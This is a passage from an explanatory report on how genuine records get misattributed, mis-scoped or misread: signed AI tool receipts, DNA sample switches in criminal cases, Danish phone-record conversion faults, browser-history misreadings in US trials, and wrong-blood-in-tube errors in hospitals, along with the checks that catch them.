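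Many of the 91 involve no wrong label. KEGG, a database of biological pathways, offers analyses on its website that its API lacks. An agent using the API can't run those analyses, but the records it retrieves can still be accurate. The audit is therefore most useful for its individual cases, which show ordinary scientific databases returning valid answers that are easy to mistake for something else.

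### Before or after the signature

Basu's harness signs each receipt after the tool returns and before the model sees the output, so the signature preserves any mistake made by that point.

When a tool call goes to the wrong target, such as a staging server, the error occurs before anyone signs the output. But if the staging server signs its own output, the key or a server name in the signed content may reveal the mistake.

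A tool output can get the wrong label before or after it is signed. If a wrapper puts staging's size in production's row before the harness signs the output, the harness signs the wrong pairing. If a service signs a correct answer that then goes to the wrong client, the signed content can reveal the error if it identifies the intended client. A signed request number would not have been enough in the MCP bug, because both clients had used the same number.

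Scope errors usually arise before signing. If an API ignores one of two filters in a request, the receipt can contain a hash of the full request alongside a count that reflects only one filter. The request and the count are both authentic, and a service that signs its own answers would sign the same count. When a service cuts a list short, signing the total number of matches along with the number returned would help, if the service supplies that total.

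An output can also acquire a wrong meaning before or after signing. Expression Atlas left out the unit before any harness could sign the values. The agent misread the MACS2 score after receiving it, so a signed copy of the output would still be correct, and someone could use it to correct the conclusion. With stale data, the receipt's timestamp can mislead because it gives the time of the call. If a tool fetches last week's backup status from a cache this morning, the signed record carries this morning's time.

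## DNA samples switched while the chain of custody looked sound

Crime laboratories depend on a chain of custody, a record that does much the same job as a signed log. It lists each person who held a piece of evidence, when they received it and passed it on, and which seal the package carried. The Ministerie van Veiligheid en Justitie's *Brief van de Minister van Veiligheid en Justitie* (2011), a letter to the Dutch parliament about errors in DNA work, explains the term as the logistics and management of evidence. A broken seal or a gap in the list is a sign that somebody may have tampered with the evidence on the way.

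The custody record begins when someone first labels a package with a name, so it can't show whether the name was right. It also contains little about what happens after the laboratory opens the package. To obtain a DNA profile, a set of numbers that differs between almost any two people, a technician extracts DNA from the sample, copies it many times (amplification) and loads the copies into a genetic analyzer. The material moves to a new tube several times, and each tube needs the right name. If two tubes are swapped, the custody record is still accurate, because both samples were in the laboratory with the technician it lists. An intact custody record also doesn't help when software misreads a genuine digital file.

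### Two cousins in Las Vegas

On 6 November 2001, a masked man in a blue hooded sweatshirt broke into a house in Las Vegas and made the woman who lived there drive him to a cash machine. He ran off when her husband spotted the car. Police later saw two cousins nearby, Dwayne Jackson, 18, and Howard Grissom, 15, and followed them to a house, where a car outside contained a blue sweatshirt and a ski mask. Both cousins denied the robbery and gave DNA samples. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas police reveal DNA error put wrong man in prison*, a technician at the police laboratory then put each cousin's DNA in the other's vial. DNA from the clothing matched the vial with Jackson's name on it.

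Both cousins' DNA was genuine, and so was the match. The head of the police forensic bureau explained in the Las Vegas Sun's *Metro reviewing DNA cases after error led to wrongful conviction* (2011) that the DNA was linked to the wrong names late in the process, during either amplification or the loading of the analyzer.

Jackson told his lawyer he was innocent but, facing a possible life sentence, accepted a plea deal, so no trial tested the DNA match. Police first said he had served nearly four years. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Committee OKs $1.5 million settlement for wrongly imprisoned man* gives a more exact figure of 1,112 days in jail or prison, a little over three years, plus six months on parole.

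The laboratory had already switched the labels on two other men's samples in 2001, and prosecutors charged one of them, Lazaro Sotolusson, with two rapes before a defence expert found the error. The laboratory then reviewed all its DNA samples for similar clerical mistakes. The review missed Jackson's case because the vials were correctly labelled but contained the wrong DNA.

The other chance came in early 2008, when Grissom went to a Nevada prison for a different robbery and the prison sent his DNA to the same laboratory. The laboratory compared prisoners' DNA only with evidence from open cases, and it considered the 2001 robbery solved because Jackson had been convicted of it. As a result, nobody ran the comparison that would have shown the conviction was wrong.

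Grissom left prison in 2010, and within three months police in California arrested him for a violent attack on a woman. When he entered prison there, the state sent his DNA to CODIS, the national database, which also searches solved cases. That autumn, CODIS matched his DNA to the sweatshirt from Las Vegas.

The database and the laboratory's file now named different men for the same sweatshirt. The disagreement didn't show which was wrong, and the laboratory took seven months to recheck the evidence and confirm the switch. More than nine years had passed since the robbery. The police paid Jackson $1.5 million and began reviewing 225 to 250 other cases that the technician had handled. A public defender who had often opposed the technician in court nevertheless described him as thorough and honest, according to Mower, in *Police technician whose DNA error sent wrong man to prison resigns*.

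### Two labels in Florida

In the Florida case, a police evidence technician switched the labels on two DNA samples before they reached the state crime laboratory. One sample came from Andrew Lingard, a suspect in a 2004 break-in and rape at an apartment in Altamonte Springs. The other came from the victim's boyfriend, whom police did not suspect. WFTV's *DNA Mix Up Leads to Rape Case Review in Florida* (2011) reports that the laboratory analyst and the colleague who reviewed the analyst's work both missed the switch. They had 46 years of experience between them, according to WFTV's *New DNA test given to convicted rapist after mix-up*.

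Here too, the samples were genuine. Lingard went to prison for life, but if the evidence matched the sample labeled with Lingard's name, the DNA on the evidence was really the boyfriend's, and a boyfriend's DNA in the apartment has an obvious innocent explanation.

The error came to light in September 2011, seven years after the crime, when the FBI told the state about a recent match to Lingard's DNA. Prison Legal News' *Florida DNA Mix-Up Raises Questions about Rapist’s Conviction* explains that state officials realized something was wrong because Lingard had already been in prison for four years. Two specialists had missed the mistake in the file. The laboratory began reviewing six months of its cases.

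Lingard may still be guilty. The victim had picked him out of a lineup, and a judge allowed a private laboratory to run a new test. This time the police took two fresh swabs from Lingard and sealed and labeled them in front of his lawyer. In December 2011 the State Attorney's Office announced in *DNA Results in Andrew Lingard Case* (2011) that the new test had found his DNA on a previously untested pair of the victim's underwear. The prosecutor argued that the mislabeling had done Lingard no harm, while his lawyer expected to seek a second opinion. Even if the new result is right, the original match was worthless as evidence against him. A mislabeled record can lead to a true conclusion by luck, or because other evidence happens to support the same conclusion.

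### Which checks would have found the switches

Testing a sample again sounds like the natural safeguard, but it works only if the second test starts from a point before the switch.

| Check | Jackson and Grissom | Lingard and the boyfriend |
|---|---|---|
| Run the amplified DNA through the analyzer again | Only if the switch happened during loading | No |
| Start again from the swabs the police took | Yes | No, the swabs had the wrong names |
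| Give the stored swabs to another laboratory for a blind test | Yes | No, for the same reason |
| Take a new swab from the suspect | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the profile's sex fits the person named | No, both are male | No, both are male |
| Compare with DNA from a later arrest or crime | Yes, possible from early 2008 | Yes, but only once such a match existed |

In a blind test, the analyst doesn't know which result colleagues expect, so their expectations can't lead the analyst to see a match. But blinding can't correct a sample that arrived under the wrong name. In the backup example, asking the same tool about "production" again would likewise reach the staging server.

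A new swab would very probably have exposed both errors before anybody went to prison, because the results would have agreed only if a technician had made the same switch twice. A swab also costs far less than $1.5 million. But the person must still be available and their DNA must not have changed, and a laboratory can't collect a fresh sample from a crime scene in the same way.

Comparing a sample with known facts can reveal a switch only if the chosen fact differs between the two people. Checking sex would have missed both switches. Lingard's imprisonment was a much better test, but it helped only because a new match turned up while he was in prison. In Las Vegas, comparing Grissom's prison sample with solved cases would have exposed the error more than two and a half years earlier, although Jackson had already left prison by then. The laboratory has since made that comparison a rule.

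### How often laboratories switch samples

Cases like these make the news because they went badly wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often laboratories switch samples. Exonerations aren't a much better guide, because nobody can be exonerated until someone finds the error. LaPorte (2018), in *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations*, examined 133 American cases in which DNA cleared a convicted person and a national registry lists forensic science as a contributing factor. Only seven involved DNA testing in the original case, and Jackson's is one of only two convictions in the group from after 2000.

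The best counts come from the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the Dutch government's forensic laboratory, whose staff report irregularities even when they catch them in time. *Error rates in forensic DNA analysis* (Kloosterman, Sjerps and Quak, 2014) analyzes the NFI's records for 2008 to 2012, and *Framework for Registration, Classification and Evaluation of errors in the Forensic DNA Typing Process* (Kloosterman, 2014) breaks the figures down by year.

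The NFI's *Achtergrondinformatie bij meldingsoverzichten*, a guide to these records, defines a mix-up as an exchange of sample material and contamination as the unwanted transfer of biological material from a person or trace to a piece of evidence. A mix-up can leave two clean profiles under each other's names, while contamination puts someone else's DNA into the sample. The table covers errors that arose at the NFI, with rates calculated from its counts.

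| Year | DNA analyses | Mix-ups | Per 10,000 analyses | Contaminations | Per 10,000 analyses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 66,391 | 24 | 3.6 | 49 | 7.4 |
| 2009 | 82,896 | 32 | 3.9 | 56 | 6.8 |
| 2010 | 89,977 | 25 | 2.8 | 57 | 6.3 |
| 2011 | 100,407 | 30 | 3.0 | 130 | 12.9 |
| 2012 | 132,456 | 34 | 2.6 | 135 | 10.2 |
| Total | 472,127 | 145 | 3.1 | 427 | 9.0 |

That is one known mix-up in about 3,300 analyses and one contamination in about 1,100. Kleuskens (2015), in *Forensic Science Quality Management*, attributes the growth in contamination reports partly to a more sensitive DNA method introduced in 2011 and to a growing database of staff and police profiles. Both help reveal contamination that would once have gone unnoticed, so the jump in 2011 doesn't necessarily mean the work got worse.

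Laboratories detect contamination and sample mix-ups differently. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI) recorded 501 contaminations, including those from outside sources and in work unrelated to cases, and 238 of them were found in control samples. Some controls are blanks, which contain no DNA and should produce no profile. A blank won't reveal that two clean samples have been switched. In the NFI's early years, staff often noticed a mix-up because a second analysis of a sample gave a different profile from the first. In a 1999 case, the profiles from the bones of a male and a female victim were switched.

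In an independent review of the NFI's records from 1997 to 2010, *Meldingen als teken van kwaliteit*, de Knijff and Lindemans (2011) counted 182 mix-ups, seven of which required a revised report, and 386 cases of contamination, 14 of which did. So about 96% of the known errors of each kind required no revision. The percentage leaves out any error that nobody discovered, and until 2010 a similar count in Las Vegas would have left out the error in Jackson's case.

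Between 2008 and 2012, the NFI learned that it had reported 21 wrong conclusions to the authorities: three false matches, 14 missed matches and four that involved both. Kloosterman doesn't say how many began with a mix-up. Thirteen arose after the laboratory analysis, when somebody wrongly evaluated or reported a correct result. In Kansas, a missed match caused by a mislabeled blood sample freed a man whom prosecutors later charged with a series of rapes and a murder, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported.

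An American laboratory had a similar rate of mix-ups. The Los Angeles Times' *The danger of DNA* cites records the newspaper obtained from the Santa Clara County crime laboratory, which show three accidental switches and 23 contaminations in about 3,100 cases from 2003 to 2007, or about one known switch per 1,000 cases. The Dutch rate is lower because it is counted per analysis, and a typical case involves several analyses. The NFI recorded 81 mix-ups from 2008 to 2010, and its table of yearly requests, *Tabel waaruit blijkt in hoeveel gevallen meldingen …*, lists 87,122 requests for those years, which gives about one mix-up per 1,100 requests. The close agreement between the two laboratories is partly luck, because Santa Clara had only three switches.

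Both sets of figures are probably too low, though nobody can calculate how many errors were missed from a list of those discovered. William Thompson, a criminologist who studied the Californian records for the newspaper, thought that laboratories catch only a small fraction of their mistakes. Kloosterman also expects a significant number of wrong conclusions to go undetected.

More recent evidence comes mostly from proficiency tests, in which laboratories analyze samples whose answers the organizers can check. These tests also reveal correct results recorded in the wrong place. *Study of CTS DNA Proficiency Tests with Regard to DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a 2022 review, found seven discordant results without an obvious cause. In five, the laboratory had obtained the right profile and apparently ticked the wrong box on the form. *GITAD 2020*, which reviews twenty years of another test, found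 that copying results onto the form was the most common source of error for one group of samples. These forms differ from a laboratory's usual reports, so such errors may be less common in ordinary casework. Automation should remove some of this copying. Laboratories have been able to send profiles to the Dutch DNA database automatically since September 2025, and the database's 2025 annual report (NDD) calls this method less prone to error.

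Even a low rate of mistakes matters because the DNA comparison itself is so precise. Suppose *m* is the probability that an innocent person's profile matches the evidence by coincidence, and *e* is the probability that the laboratory reports a match by mistake when the profiles differ. The probability of a false match is then

*P* = *m* + (1 − *m*) · *e*

The NFI's seven known reports containing a false match, divided by its 472,127 analyses, suggest that *e* is about one in 67,000. This estimate is rough, since many analyses could not have produced a false match and some false matches may remain undiscovered. But if *m* is one in a billion, *e* is about 15,000 times as large, so a DNA test a thousand times more discriminating would barely change the result.

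Kloosterman and colleagues recommend that when a court asks or something suggests a mistake, experts report the probability of an undetected error separately from the probability of a coincidental match. They want an estimate for the particular case and call general error rates "irrelevant" for that purpose. A court can't learn from a laboratory's average error rate whether anyone went back to the original swab.

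## Authentic digital evidence that software misread

Digital evidence is easier to re-examine than DNA. A copy of a disk can be exact, and examining it doesn't use it up, so anyone who doubts a report can read the same data again years later. But courts mostly see the report, which a program makes from the copy, and the program can misread an exact copy.

### What a matching hash proves

An investigator who seizes a computer normally connects its disk through a write blocker, a device that allows the disk to be read but not changed. A program then copies every bit, including what remains of deleted files, and computes a hash of the disk and another of the copy. If the hashes match, the disk and the copy are almost certainly identical. Anyone can later confirm that the copy hasn't changed by computing its hash again.

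Phones are harder because they keep writing data while they are switched on. Investigators often hash the files they extracted, which shows that nobody has changed the extraction but not that it matches everything on the phone.

The copy is a long series of bytes that few people could read, so a program called a parser turns it into a report with columns such as "page", "time" and "number of visits". The parser has no part in the hash comparison, so two parsers can produce contradictory reports from one copy, and its hash will be correct both times. Hashing the report as well would preserve the parser's mistakes, just as signing a tool receipt preserves the mistakes of its adapter.

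### Missing calls and misplaced masts in Denmark

Danish police can obtain a court order for phone records that show who called whom, when, and through which mast. From November 2010, phone companies sent these records to a national police unit, the Telecenter, which converted them into a uniform spreadsheet for detectives, lawyers and courts. *The use of historical call data records as evidence* (Lentz and Sunde, 2021) reports that the raw files came in 100 formats, with 30 ways of writing a date, and that one person maintained the conversion software.

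In June 2019 the authorities told defence lawyers that the converter had been losing rows, each of which describes one call, text message or internet session. The history is in *Afrapportering* (2021), the final report of Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen, the independent group that supervised the review of affected cases. A timer in the system sometimes sent a spreadsheet to the police before the conversion had finished. An update, probably in May 2013, slowed the loading of data and made the system skip parts of files.

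Even if every row in the spreadsheet was correct, its scope was wrong, because readers took it for everything the phone company had supplied when it was only part of that. Lentz and Sunde point out that this could be catastrophic for a defendant with an alibi. Someone who truthfully claims to have phoned from across town will look like a liar if the row for that call is missing. In July 2019 the Director of Public Prosecutions told prosecutors to be very cautious about treating a missing record as a sign that no call took place.

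The converter also gave the wrong location for some masts. The phone companies and the police used different map coordinate systems, and for a time the software converted some positions twice. This moved masts about 222 metres from their positions in the raw data, and another fault moved some by about 100 metres. The Telecenter corrected its software in November 2016, but not the spreadsheets it had already sent. In July 2019 a police district reported a misplaced mast in one of them, and a search the next month found nearly 350 affected deliveries.

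Comparing the number of rows in the raw file and the spreadsheet was the easiest way to find missing calls. The Telecenter tried this in November 2018 after a police district complained. It checked 60 random cases, found differences in a few, and decided that the system had no general fault. It found the pattern only after a second complaint, when it checked two years of requests. A difference in row counts could be harmless, because the converter deliberately dropped duplicates and rows that the companies used only for billing. The comparison also could not reveal a misplaced mast, because that error did not change the number of rows.

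The consulting firm Deloitte therefore compared the two versions field by field. After removing files that it had counted more than once, it found missing rows in 1,538 of 19,501 requests, or 7.9%. It matched rows by their time, to the second, and couldn't match those that shared a second with others, so even the corrected comparison covered only about half of the rows.

Comparing a spreadsheet with the raw file can't reveal data the phone company never put in that file. In one case, a police wiretap had picked up a call missing from the company's records for the same phone. For months, the company had supplied no data on calls made over 4G or wifi. Company lists of masts also contained errors. Lentz and Sunde cite a newspaper investigation that compared each mast's address with its coordinates and found the two more than 100 kilometres apart in one case.

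The review still found no conviction to reopen. It examined about 5,000 closed cases, according to *Opsamling på tematilsyn om teledata* (2021) by Rigsadvokaten, the Director of Public Prosecutions. Police districts had checked 489 of these cases for missing rows and found them in 96. But the missing rows seldom concerned a phone or a time that mattered, and Den uafhængige kontrol- og styregruppe i teledatasagen found no case in which phone data were the only evidence of where a suspect had been.

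The result is reassuring about the verdicts, but the headline figure needs two qualifications. In one case, which the convicted person took to the court that handles reopenings, the reviewers found errors that could have affected the outcome but judged that these errors did not meet the legal conditions for a new trial. In 24 others, neither the raw data nor the original spreadsheet had survived, so the reviewers had to work from the case papers.

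### Eighty-four visits in the Casey Anthony trial

Casey Anthony stood trial in Florida in 2011 for the murder of her daughter Caylee. Prosecutors used a browser history recovered from the computer in her parents' home to try to show that she had planned it. John Bradley, a software developer, testified that on 21 March 2008 someone had searched a website for "chloroform" 84 times, according to ABC7's *Testimony in Casey Anthony trial focuses on web searches*. Bradley couldn't say who had made the searches.

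The browser history came from a deleted Firefox file, and the sheriff's office had two reports on it. According to Forensic Focus' *Computer Evidence in the Casey Anthony Trial*, which quotes Bradley, a program called NetAnalysis produced the first in August 2008, and Bradley's own program, CacheBack, produced the second in December 2009. The NetAnalysis report showed one visit to the chloroform page.

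After the trial, the developer of NetAnalysis obtained the file and decoded the important rows by hand, as described in Digital Detective's *Digital Evidence Discrepancies*. The file is plain text but awkward to read. Each row describes one web page as a series of pairs. Each pair gives a column number and then either a value or the code of a cell elsewhere in the file that holds it. Column 82 is the page's address and column 86 is the number of visits. A row without column 86 means one visit.

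| | MySpace, in the file | Chloroform page, in the file | Chloroform page, in CacheBack's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of last visit | 15:16:13 | 15:16:34 | 15:16:13 |
| Number of visits | 84 | 1 (no column 86) | 84 |

CacheBack had failed to recover the MySpace row, and that row's time and count appeared beside the chloroform page. Both values were genuine but were attached to the wrong page. The count of 84 alone might have come from somewhere else, but the match is hard to explain as coincidence when the time also matches the MySpace row to the second.

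The chloroform row would have raised doubts even without a second program. Its first and last visits point to the same cell, so they have the same time, which makes no sense for a page that somebody opened 84 times. The row also records that the visitor arrived from a Google search for "how to make chloroform", so the search was real and the error was in the number of visits to the page.

Digital Detective sells NetAnalysis and had an interest in showing that its competitor was wrong. But anyone with the file can decode the same rows, and Bradley reached the same answer after reworking CacheBack. Both programs missed some of the file's 9,075 rows. CacheBack recovered 8,557, and the NetAnalysis version of the time recovered 8,877. A later version of NetAnalysis recovered 9,060, and the other 15 had no address. Counting rows, as the Danish police did, would have revealed the missing rows, but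 not that one page had another page's count.

The examiner had turned to a second program because the old version of NetAnalysis couldn't adjust times for daylight saving, and the examiner wanted local time. CacheBack at first recovered nothing from the file, so Bradley worked on it for a few nights until it recovered data. The sheriff's office then had two reports that disagreed about a central piece of evidence, well over a year before the trial.

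Bradley learned of the other report while testifying. According to the prosecutors' account in ABA Journal's *Casey Anthony Prosecutors Defend Their Ethics, Cite Misdirected Email on Software Issues*, he advised them on 23 June to use the program that had found one visit, and on 27 June they and the defence agreed that this was right. The defence questioned the police examiner about the discrepancy in court on 1 July. But ABA Journal's *Expert* reports that jurors never heard that the developer had found an error in CacheBack. They acquitted Anthony of murder on 5 July.

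Checking one program against another helps less when the same supplier made both, because they can share a fault. In March 2020 a supplier told the Danish police that two of its programs for reading phones had been showing wrong times for files from iPhones, such as when a photograph was created. The fault had been in the specialists' program since October 2017 and in the one used by local police since December 2019. An officer who compared the two programs in January 2020 could have found that they agreed on a wrong time.

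### A search at 2:27 or 6:24

In January 2022 Karen Read and two other women found Read's boyfriend, the Boston police officer John O'Keefe, lying in the snow outside a house in Canton, Massachusetts. Prosecutors accused Read of hitting him with her car. The defence argued that people at a party in the house had killed him and were framing her. Jennifer McCabe, one of the women with Read that morning, had a Google search for "hos long to die in cold" on her phone.

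McCabe testified that Read had asked for the search once they had found O'Keefe, shortly after 6 a.m. WBUR (2024) reported that at the first trial the defence showed jurors phone data that seemed to put the search four hours earlier. Cellebrite software, which police use to read phones, had given the search a time of 2:27 a.m. and marked it as deleted. If McCabe had searched then, she would have known that O'Keefe was dying outside long before anyone reported finding him.

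Everyone accepted that the phone contained both the search and the time, but they disputed what the time referred to. Jessica Hyde, a prosecution witness, testified at the second trial in May 2025 that McCabe had opened a browser tab at 2:27 for something unrelated, left it open, and used it again for the search at 6:24, according to CBS News' *Forensic expert Jessica Hyde testifies at Karen Read trial*. The tab's record held the text of the later search beside the time when the tab had been opened or brought to the front. Hyde also concluded that no user had deleted the search.

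On this account, the defence's time was genuine but misinterpreted. A second program would have been less useful than in Florida, because any program that read the record correctly would have found 2:27 in it. To find out what makes the phone write that time, Ian Whiffin of Cellebrite recreated the data on test devices, where the time of each action was known, Boston 25 News reported. He found that the timestamp marked when the tab came into view.

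The defence's examiner, Richard Green, testified at the first trial that the search took place at 2:27. At the second trial, a defence lawyer suggested that Apple's secret source code would be better evidence than any test. Hyde replied that examiners accept testing as a way to learn how software behaves. That seems right if the test phone runs the same software, because the other side can repeat the test and should be able to expose a wrong explanation. Whiffin's employer did have a stake in the matter, because its program had produced the misleading entry.

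The first trial ended with a hung jury. In June 2025 the second jury acquitted Read of murder and manslaughter and convicted her of drunk driving. Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened at 2:27.

### How courts separate authenticity from accuracy

In US federal courts, a party offering evidence must first show that the evidence is what the party claims it is. Two provisions added in December 2017 let a qualified person do this in a written certificate instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generated, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file. For copies, the certificate will usually state that the hashes match.

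The committee that drafted the rules explained in its notes that a certificate settles only authenticity. A certified spreadsheet came from the computer named in the certificate, but the other side may still argue that the figures in it are unreliable. It may also dispute who put the data on a disk, or whether they have anything to do with the case. A certificate under Rule 902(14) could have covered an exact copy of Anthony's browser history without lending any support to the count of 84. (Her trial and Read's took place in state courts, which have their own rules.)

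If an expert presents the software's findings, Rule 702 requires the judge to consider whether the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably. A party can avoid this test by offering the program's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707, open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026, would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a witness giving that evidence would have to meet it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule is not in force as of late 2026, and under the normal timetable it could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. It would have made little difference in cases like Anthony's and Read's, where experts did testify.

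Danish prosecutors stopped using phone records at trials for two months from August 2019. Since that October, they have had to base such evidence largely on the raw data. The police must also describe how they checked the data, and every case file includes a note by Deloitte on the known sources of error. Prosecutors told the independent group that cases now take longer to prepare, but that they seldom have to go through the underlying data in court.

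## Mislabeled blood samples in hospitals and how they are found

Before a planned transfusion, a hospital laboratory tests a sample of the patient's blood to find its group (A, B, AB or O). The patient's immune system can attack red cells from an incompatible group. An incompatible transfusion can cause organ failure and is fatal in about one case in nine, according to North Bristol NHS Trust's *The Two Sample Rule Myth Buster!*, a guide for hospital staff.

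Laboratory staff seldom meet the patients whose blood they test. They have a tube, a request form, and a label with a name, date of birth and hospital number. If the blood came from somebody else, the laboratory will file a correct result under the wrong name. Unlike other hospital laboratories, transfusion laboratories routinely count these "wrong blood in tube" errors.

### Wrong label or wrong patient

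A nurse can draw blood from the right patient and put another patient's label on the tube, or draw blood from the wrong patient and put the intended patient's label on it. In a tool output, the first error would be a wrong label and the second a wrong target. Dunbar and Kaufman, in *Factors associated with wrong blood in tube errors*, collected 331 cases from 36 centers in 11 countries in 2019 and 2020. Staff applied the wrong label in 166 cases and drew blood from the wrong patient in 158. The type of error in the other seven is unknown.

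Dunbar and Kaufman had enough information to study the causes of 260 errors. In 61%, another patient's labels or tubes were within reach when the staff member drew the blood. In 53%, nobody had confirmed the patient's identity. Gaps in training or knowledge contributed to only 3%, so most of the staff probably knew the procedure they failed to follow.

Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) collects reports of transfusion errors in the UK and publishes short case histories. *Near Miss* (Rosa, Bolton-Maggs and Molloy, 2026), its chapter on wrong blood in tube, describes a request form that gave the wrong bed number, so someone took blood from the wrong patient. In another case, a doctor drew the blood and handed the tube to a second doctor to label. The second doctor couldn't access the printer and passed the tube to a nurse, who was reluctant to label someone else's sample but worried that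 a delay might cancel the operation.

A third case shows how a well-meant correction can hide an error. A midwife registered a pregnant woman under the hospital number of another woman with the same first name, surname and year of birth. The midwife then noticed that the date of birth was wrong, assumed it was a clerical error, and changed it in the system, including in earlier records. The woman's details then matched the computer record. The laboratory discovered the mistake only because her blood group differed from the one on file.

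### How the errors came to light

Dunbar and Kaufman also recorded how each hospital found its errors:

| What revealed the error | Errors |
|---|---|
| The blood group differed from the one on file | 152 |
| The blood group differed from that of a second sample | 31 |
| Antibody results differed from those of another sample | 8 |
| The paperwork, sample and label disagreed | 71 |
| The laboratory received a sample it did not expect | 11 |
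| The ward or clinic notified the laboratory | 40 |
| Other or unknown | 18 |

Laboratory testing found 191 of the 331 mislabeled samples, or 58%. Most of these were found by a delta check, which compares a new result with the same patient's previous one. Comparing the label with the paperwork found 71 more without any test, but this works only if the two disagree, and they will match if a nurse prepares both from the wrong patient's record.

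Hospitals found all 331 errors before anyone received the wrong blood. The series can't show how many errors the hospitals missed, and it probably overstates how well the checks work.

Hospitals reported 992 cases of wrong blood in tube in 2025, up from 899 in 2024 and the most in any year, according to SHOT's *Near Miss (NM) Reporting* (2026). Staff found 804 of them, or 81%, while testing the sample or approving the result. They found another 49 after testing, often because a clinician thought the results looked wrong. The laboratory had missed these because it had no earlier record for the intended patient or because the blood happened to match that patient's group.

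Both blood groups are known for 719 of the 992 cases. In 336 of these, or 47%, the patient could have received incompatible red cells if nobody had noticed the error. Incompatible transfusions are much rarer. The *SHOT Report* (2026) from AABB, an association that sets standards for blood banks, lists eight for 2025, five of them involving red cells. AABB reports that the red cell cases exposed weaknesses in how clinical staff collect and give blood.

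The rise in reports doesn't necessarily mean that staff are making more mistakes. The National Comparative Audit of Blood Transfusion's *2022 Audit of Blood Sample Collection & Labelling* (2022) found 92 cases in October 2022, mostly at English hospitals. That rate would produce about 1,100 cases a year, but SHOT received only 734 reports for all of 2021. The audit concluded that hospitals may be leaving many cases unreported.

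### How common the error is

*Emergency departments are higher-risk locations for wrong blood in tube errors* (Dunbar, Delaney and colleagues, 2022) reports 143 wrong blood in tube errors among 1,394,862 samples from 2019, or about one in 9,750. The data came from 39 transfusion services in nine countries. Nine services found no errors, while the highest rate at any service was about one in 1,540.

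These counts include only errors found by comparing blood groups. They leave out errors the ward reported before testing, and errors where the patient named on the label had the same blood group as the patient whose blood was in the tube. Dunbar and colleagues estimated 1.23 errors per 10,000 samples in emergency departments, 0.71 on wards and 0.24 in outpatient clinics.

Sunnybrook, a large hospital in Toronto, has recorded its transfusion errors since 2005 and finds far more, about one in 1,330 samples. In *Implementation of a blood bank generated tube for second blood group determination*, Obaidallah, Downie and colleagues can't tell whether the hospital makes more errors or is better at finding them. Any comparison between hospitals has this problem, because a hospital that checks less will report fewer errors.

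### When the record on file is wrong

If a new blood group result differs from the one on file, either could be wrong. Grimm, Friedberg and colleagues (2010), in *Blood Bank Safety Practices*, asked 122 laboratories, nearly all in the United States, which result had proved correct. The older record was right in 56.5% of disagreements over 30 days, and in 33.3% of those in the laboratories' figures for a full year.

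In SHOT's figures, the older sample was the wrong one much less often, in just 58 of the 992 cases reported for 2025, or 5.9%. The two sources count different things, which may explain part of the gap. Grimm and colleagues counted every disagreement with the group on file, including any caused by laboratory mistakes, while SHOT also counts errors that staff noticed without comparing blood groups. The 30-day figure is also based on few disagreements. Even so, neither a laboratory comparing two samples nor an engineer comparing two backup receipts can safely assume that the newer one is wrong.

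A wrong record can stay on file for years and then cause harm. In 2022, UK hospitals gave five patients incompatible red cells. *Improving transfusion safety*, in The Biomedical Scientist, traces one of these transfusions to an old sample that contained another person's blood.

Testing a fresh sample can show whether the first was mislabeled. In the case of the wrong bed number, a blood count showed a shortage of every type of blood cell, unlike the patient's earlier counts. A repeat test on new blood confirmed that the first tube held someone else's blood. The hospital then also rejected the biochemistry and transfusion tubes, because the same person had filled them on the same occasion. This was sensible whether or not the results from those tubes looked odd.

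### The second-sample rule

A new patient has no blood group on file, so the laboratory has nothing to compare the first result with. UK guidance published in 2012 therefore requires two samples before a patient can receive blood matched to their group. In the United States, AABB adopted a similar standard in 2016.

American laboratories could previously test the same tube twice, which reveals testing mistakes but not whether the tube holds the wrong person's blood. Of the 74 laboratories in Grimm's survey that required two tests for new patients, only 23 required two separate samples.

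A patient who needs blood urgently doesn't have to wait for the second sample. Barnsley Hospital's *The 2-sample rule (check group)* explains that the blood bank issues group O red cells in the meantime, the safest choice for a patient whose group is uncertain. Doing this for everyone would soon exhaust the supply of group O.

Reports of American deaths somewhat support the rule. Dunbar and colleagues cite a review of 80 deaths from incompatible transfusions between 2000 and 2019, 21 of which began with wrong blood in a tube. All 21 occurred where staff did not have to compare the patient's group with an earlier record or a second sample. Seventeen happened in the first decade and four in the second. The review can't show how many deaths the rule prevented, because other practices changed over the same period.

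#### Two tubes from one needle

The rule works only if staff identify the patient again before taking the second sample. If they fill both tubes at once, they are likely to repeat any mistake about whose blood it is. A leaflet on the International Society of Blood Transfusion (ISBT) website warns that both samples will then "group identically but WRONG". It recommends separate draws at different times, ideally by different people.

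Dunbar and Kaufman list a second sample taken at the same time as the first in only two of their 260 cases. That is probably a serious undercount, because two tubes from the same wrong patient match, so the laboratory has no reason to investigate.

Staff do take this shortcut. Gopee and Morton, two doctors in Birmingham, surveyed 22 junior doctors at their hospital after several errors of this kind. All 22 knew about the rule, yet 82% admitted they had taken two samples at once and written different times on them. Five had filled both tubes themselves and asked a colleague to sign the second. The survey was small and the hospital had a known problem, so the percentage may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that two samples labeled with different times and signatures can come from a single draw.

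Some hospitals have made the shortcut harder. In 2010 the blood bank at Sunnybrook received two samples together on 16 occasions. The following year it introduced a tube, available only from the blood bank, for second samples taken within 24 hours of the first. The tube arrives in a bag with the patient's details on the outside, but it has no label, so staff still have to label it at the bedside. Barnsley Hospital also issues its own bottles for second samples, and staff sign for them.

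The special tube did not change the number of errors that Sunnybrook detected. This is weak evidence against the tube, because only 869 samples needed the extra check in 2018. At the hospital's usual rate of one detected error in 1,330 samples, fewer than one error would be expected among them. The study also can't measure the benefit of the second-sample rule, because the hospital's error records begin in 2005, the year it adopted the rule.

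The check is cheap. Obaidallah and colleagues put the cost of the 869 samples at about 10,000 Canadian dollars, or $11.50 each, including staff time. The special tube accounted for about $790 of the total. The researchers found no reports of delayed transfusions.

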